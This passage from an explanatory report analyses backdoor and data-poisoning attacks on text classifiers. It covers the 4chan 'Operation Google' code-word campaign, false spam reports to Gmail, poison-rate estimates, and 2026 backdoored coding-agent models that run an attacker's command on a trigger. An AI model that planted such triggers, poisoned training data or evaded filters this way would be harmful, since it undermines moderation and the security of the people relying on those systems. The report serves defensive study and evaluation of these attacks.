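The OLID averages seem to combine attacks with opposite aims. The ASRs for the rare word, fixed sentence and syntax attacks each match a whole number of tweets out of 240, the number of offensive tweets in the test set. The other three match whole numbers out of 620, the number of inoffensive tweets. If these are the denominators, only the first three rows of the table measure how often offensive tweets get past a filter, and the rest measure how often harmless tweets get flagged.

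An ASR of zero also needs an explanation, because even a classifier without a backdoor mislabels some texts. After the defence against the rare word, the OLID model misclassified about 165 of the 860 ordinary test tweets, but it classified all 240 offensive tweets containing the trigger as offensive. On SST-2, a clean model with 92% accuracy would probably give the target label to several percent of the triggered reviews, but the defended model gave it to none.

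The likely cause is the method's last step, which trains the model away from the target label whenever the trigger appears. The trigger may then still control the model, but by pushing it away from the target label instead of toward it. Someone who added the trigger to another user's harmless words, for instance when quoting them, could get the post flagged as offensive. ASR can't detect this because it excludes texts that already belong to the target class.

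*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) states the usual goal of a defence as minimising ASR while keeping clean accuracy high, which makes 0% better than 8%. But if a clean model scores 8% on the same triggered texts, the right target is 8%. A test on triggered texts from both classes would show whether the trigger has lost its effect.

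## What attacks on working systems show

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, in models they controlled. First-hand accounts exist for two attacks on working text filters: a 2016 campaign against toxicity filters and a series of false reports to Gmail. Both used simpler methods than a backdoor. In *evasion*, the attacker words a message so that an untampered model misreads it. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to change how the model treats texts in general, without a trigger.

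### Operation Google

On 22 September 2016, a thread on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, called for "Operation Google", a plan to "poison" machine-learning tools against online harassment. Google had just announced such tools, and Twitter had similar plans. Users would replace slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a measurement study of the board, records the proposal and its effects.

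Accounts of the code's purpose differ. *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* (Couts) reports that the participants hoped Google's system, Conversation AI, would link the code words to the slurs, so that Google would end up censoring its own name. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) describes the code as a way to avoid detection. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* mentions both aims.

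The two aims conflict, because the poisoning works only if the filter learns that "google" can be a slur, which would defeat the evasion. Operation Google therefore began as an attempt at ordinary poisoning and became evasion as people started using the words in earnest, which Couts says many did.

If the poisoning had worked, it would have looked much like a clean-label attack. Human annotators would have correctly labelled the abusive posts as hateful, and the filter would have learned to treat "google" as a sign of hate. But unlike a backdoor, the plan gave no one private control of the model, because the participants announced the word publicly and wanted everyone's posts to set off the filter.

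The campaign was also small outside 4chan. In the study's 1% sample of public tweets, the most popular of five campaign hashtags appeared in 5 of about 3 million tweets on its busiest day. On 4chan's /pol/ board, "google" appeared at over five times its normal rate on the first day, but the burst had died down by 26 September. Use of the two main slurs on the board didn't visibly change, so users seem to have added the code words rather than replaced the slurs with them.

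Neither this study nor Magu and colleagues tested whether a deployed filter's behaviour changed. Couts predicted that the plan would fail because Google's system could already distinguish racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones, but he cited no test of this.

Magu and colleagues' experiment suggests that classifiers can learn the distinction, but not easily. They labelled 1,999 tweets containing code words, about half of them hateful, and trained a simple word-based classifier on them. In cross-validation, it classified 79% of the tweets correctly. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. False alarms would matter more in practice, because most people who mention Skype or Google mean the companies. If one in 100 tweets with a code word were hateful, only about 3% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. A platform that used it would flag harmless mentions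 of Google, which is roughly what the campaign wanted.

### False reports to Gmail

In the Gmail case, spammers tampered with training data. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported large amounts of spam as "not spam". Gmail's filter learns partly from such reports, and the groups were trying to shift the boundary between what it accepts and what it blocks. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

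This was ordinary poisoning. The false reports work like the changed labels in a dirty-label attack, but Bursztein mentions no trigger. Ordinary poisoning can be hard to tell from a backdoor, because a spammer's messages may share wording that the filter then learns to classify as legitimate. The attack would be a backdoor if the spammers had chosen a pattern in advance and kept it for later use.

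Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the attempts worked, but a 2008 laboratory study showed that poisoning a spam filter is possible. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. The owner of a filter will notice when it becomes useless, whereas backdoored classifiers kept their normal accuracy when 1% of SST-2 was poisoned.

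The safeguards that Bursztein recommends reflect this difference. They include comparing each new version of a filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and keeping a curated set of messages that every new version must classify correctly before release. Both should catch a filter that has begun to accept spam in general, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, since neither the traffic nor the curated messages would contain the trigger often enough to reveal it.

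A third safeguard limits how much of the training data can come from any one user or internet address. This would hinder a backdoor attack too, because the attacker would need many accounts. It wouldn't rule one out, though, since Bursztein also describes busy black markets in accounts and addresses.

Gmail has also faced evasion. One spammer hid a list of reputable web domains where the recipient never saw it, hoping that the filter would count them in the email's favour. Gröndahl and colleagues exploited the same weakness by adding friendly words to hateful posts. Neither method requires access to the training data.

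### How much poison an outsider could plant

One percent of SST-2's 6,920 training sentences is about 69 short texts, which one person could write in an afternoon. Getting them into someone else's training set with the intended labels is harder.

Operation Google illustrates the first difficulty. If a developer had built a training set of 6,920 tweets by sampling Twitter at random on the campaign's busiest day, the set would have had about a 1% chance of including even one tweet with the most popular hashtag. Counting hashtags understates the campaign's size, since people also used the code words without them. But even if the true number of tweets was 100 times larger, the developer would have picked up about one, and a 1% poison rate requires 69. Twitter's volume was about 300 million tweets a day, as implied by the study's 1% sample, so poisoning 1% of them would have required 3 million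 tweets.

Real datasets are rarely random samples, which can help an attacker. HSOL and OLID, for example, contain tweets found by keyword search. An attacker who guessed the keywords could write posts containing them, and those posts could make up a much larger share of the dataset than they would of a random sample. The attacker would also have to post before the developers collected the data, usually without knowing when that would be.

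The labels are a bigger obstacle. If an outsider publishes hateful posts containing the trigger, honest annotators will label them hateful, and the filter will learn to associate the trigger with hate. A dirty-label attack requires the filter to associate the trigger with non-hateful text.

An outsider who can't change labels can publish harmless posts that contain the trigger, which amounts to clean-label poisoning. In Lyu's clean-label tests on HSOL, a rare-word trigger at a 1% poison rate succeeded about as often as it would against a clean model. The syntax trigger succeeded much more often, but an attacker who uses it must write every post in an odd grammatical form.

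The Gmail case shows that feedback systems remove this obstacle, because users supply the labels when a filter learns from their reports. A moderation system that retrained on user reports or successful appeals could give outsiders similar influence unless staff checked the labels first.

It is also unclear whether an attacker would need more than 69 poisoned texts if the training set were larger. A platform might train its filter on a million posts, 1% of which is 10,000. The attacker would need that many if success depends on the share of poisoned texts, but a few dozen might still be enough if it depends on the count. Experiments that vary the poison rate on a dataset of fixed size can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the count and the share rise together.

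Souly and colleagues' figure of about 250 documents suggests that, for large language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, points out that a few hundred files are easy to miss in such large and varied training data.

Although 250 and 69 are similar numbers, they describe different kinds of training. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents went into general language models, while the 69 sentences would go into a classifier that learns one task from labelled examples. Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments showed that the figure of 250 doesn't apply to all language models either. A platform can't use either number to work out how many poisoned posts its filter could tolerate.

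### Shared models in November 2026

Someone who publishes a finished model avoids these obstacles because they choose the texts, the labels and the poison rate. Recent warnings therefore concentrate on shared models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a 12 November post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run malicious code. Microsoft labels the post as research, and the post's summary describes what such poisoning can do rather than an attack on a particular victim.

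Three of the same people also worked on a laboratory demonstration published that month. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in material a coding agent was reading. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 96.2%. Nearly all of that should be due to the backdoor, since a clean agent has no reason to issue the command. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean baseline on standard tests, which would give users a reason to prefer them.

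A second Microsoft team demonstrated an attack called Lazarus the same week. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the team implanted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

Its main advice is to compare a model's weights with those of the original version, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant makes large changes in a few places. This check would probably work less well for data-poisoning attacks on sentiment and hate speech classifiers. The classifier learns the backdoor during the same fine-tuning that teaches it the task, so the two sets of changes would be mixed.

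Attackers did tamper with shared models that month, but without training them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises a scan by the security firm malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The scan found five malicious language models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Three of them acted when the user typed an everyday phrase, which makes them resemble backdoored models. However, the attackers had put the malicious instructions in a template, a small script stored with the weights that formats each prompt, so the file could be cleaned without changing the weights.

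The firm could find the malicious models because templates are readable text, and a program can check hundreds of thousands of them for suspicious instructions. The same scan would miss a backdoor stored in the weights, and it would have little to examine in a BERT-type classifier, which normally has no such template. The count of five malicious models out of 3.27 million therefore covers only one kind of tampering and can't be used to estimate how many shared classifiers contain a trained backdoor.

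### Why a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

None of these incidents was a trained backdoor in a deployed sentiment or hate speech classifier. Such backdoors may exist undetected, because a classifier's owner would have little chance of noticing one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

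Even a successful use of the backdoor would look like an ordinary mistake, because hate speech filters miss many posts and get worse as language changes. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) tested models from Davidson and colleagues on newer posts and found that accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. A moderator who finds an abusive post with a stray token in it has no particular reason to suspect that someone tampered with the filter's training.

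Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, notes that victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one, so the most successful operations never become public.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* deployed classifiers contain backdoors and each has an independent probability *d* of being discovered and made public. The chance of hearing about none of them is

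(1 − *d*)^*n*

If ten backdoors existed and each had a 5% chance of being disclosed, the probability of no disclosures would be about 60%, so seeing none would be weak evidence against the backdoors' existence. If each had a 50% chance, the probability would be only 0.1%, and seeing none would be strong evidence. The true chance of disclosure, *d*, is unknown, but secret triggers and normal accuracy both lower it.

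A better reason to think that such backdoors are rare is that attackers have easier alternatives. Someone who wants to post abuse can misspell abusive words or replace them with harmless ones, and Ali and colleagues describe both as common ways around moderation. Both methods are free and work on filters that the attacker has never tampered with. Someone who wants to change a product's rating can submit ratings directly. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, which did not require fooling a sentiment classifier.

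A backdoor would be worth the extra effort mainly to an attacker who needs to get past the same filter repeatedly with wording that the platform won't learn to block. Code words lose their value once a platform adds them to its training data. A secret trigger could keep working much longer, at least until the platform replaced the model or retrained it on data that weakened the backdoor.
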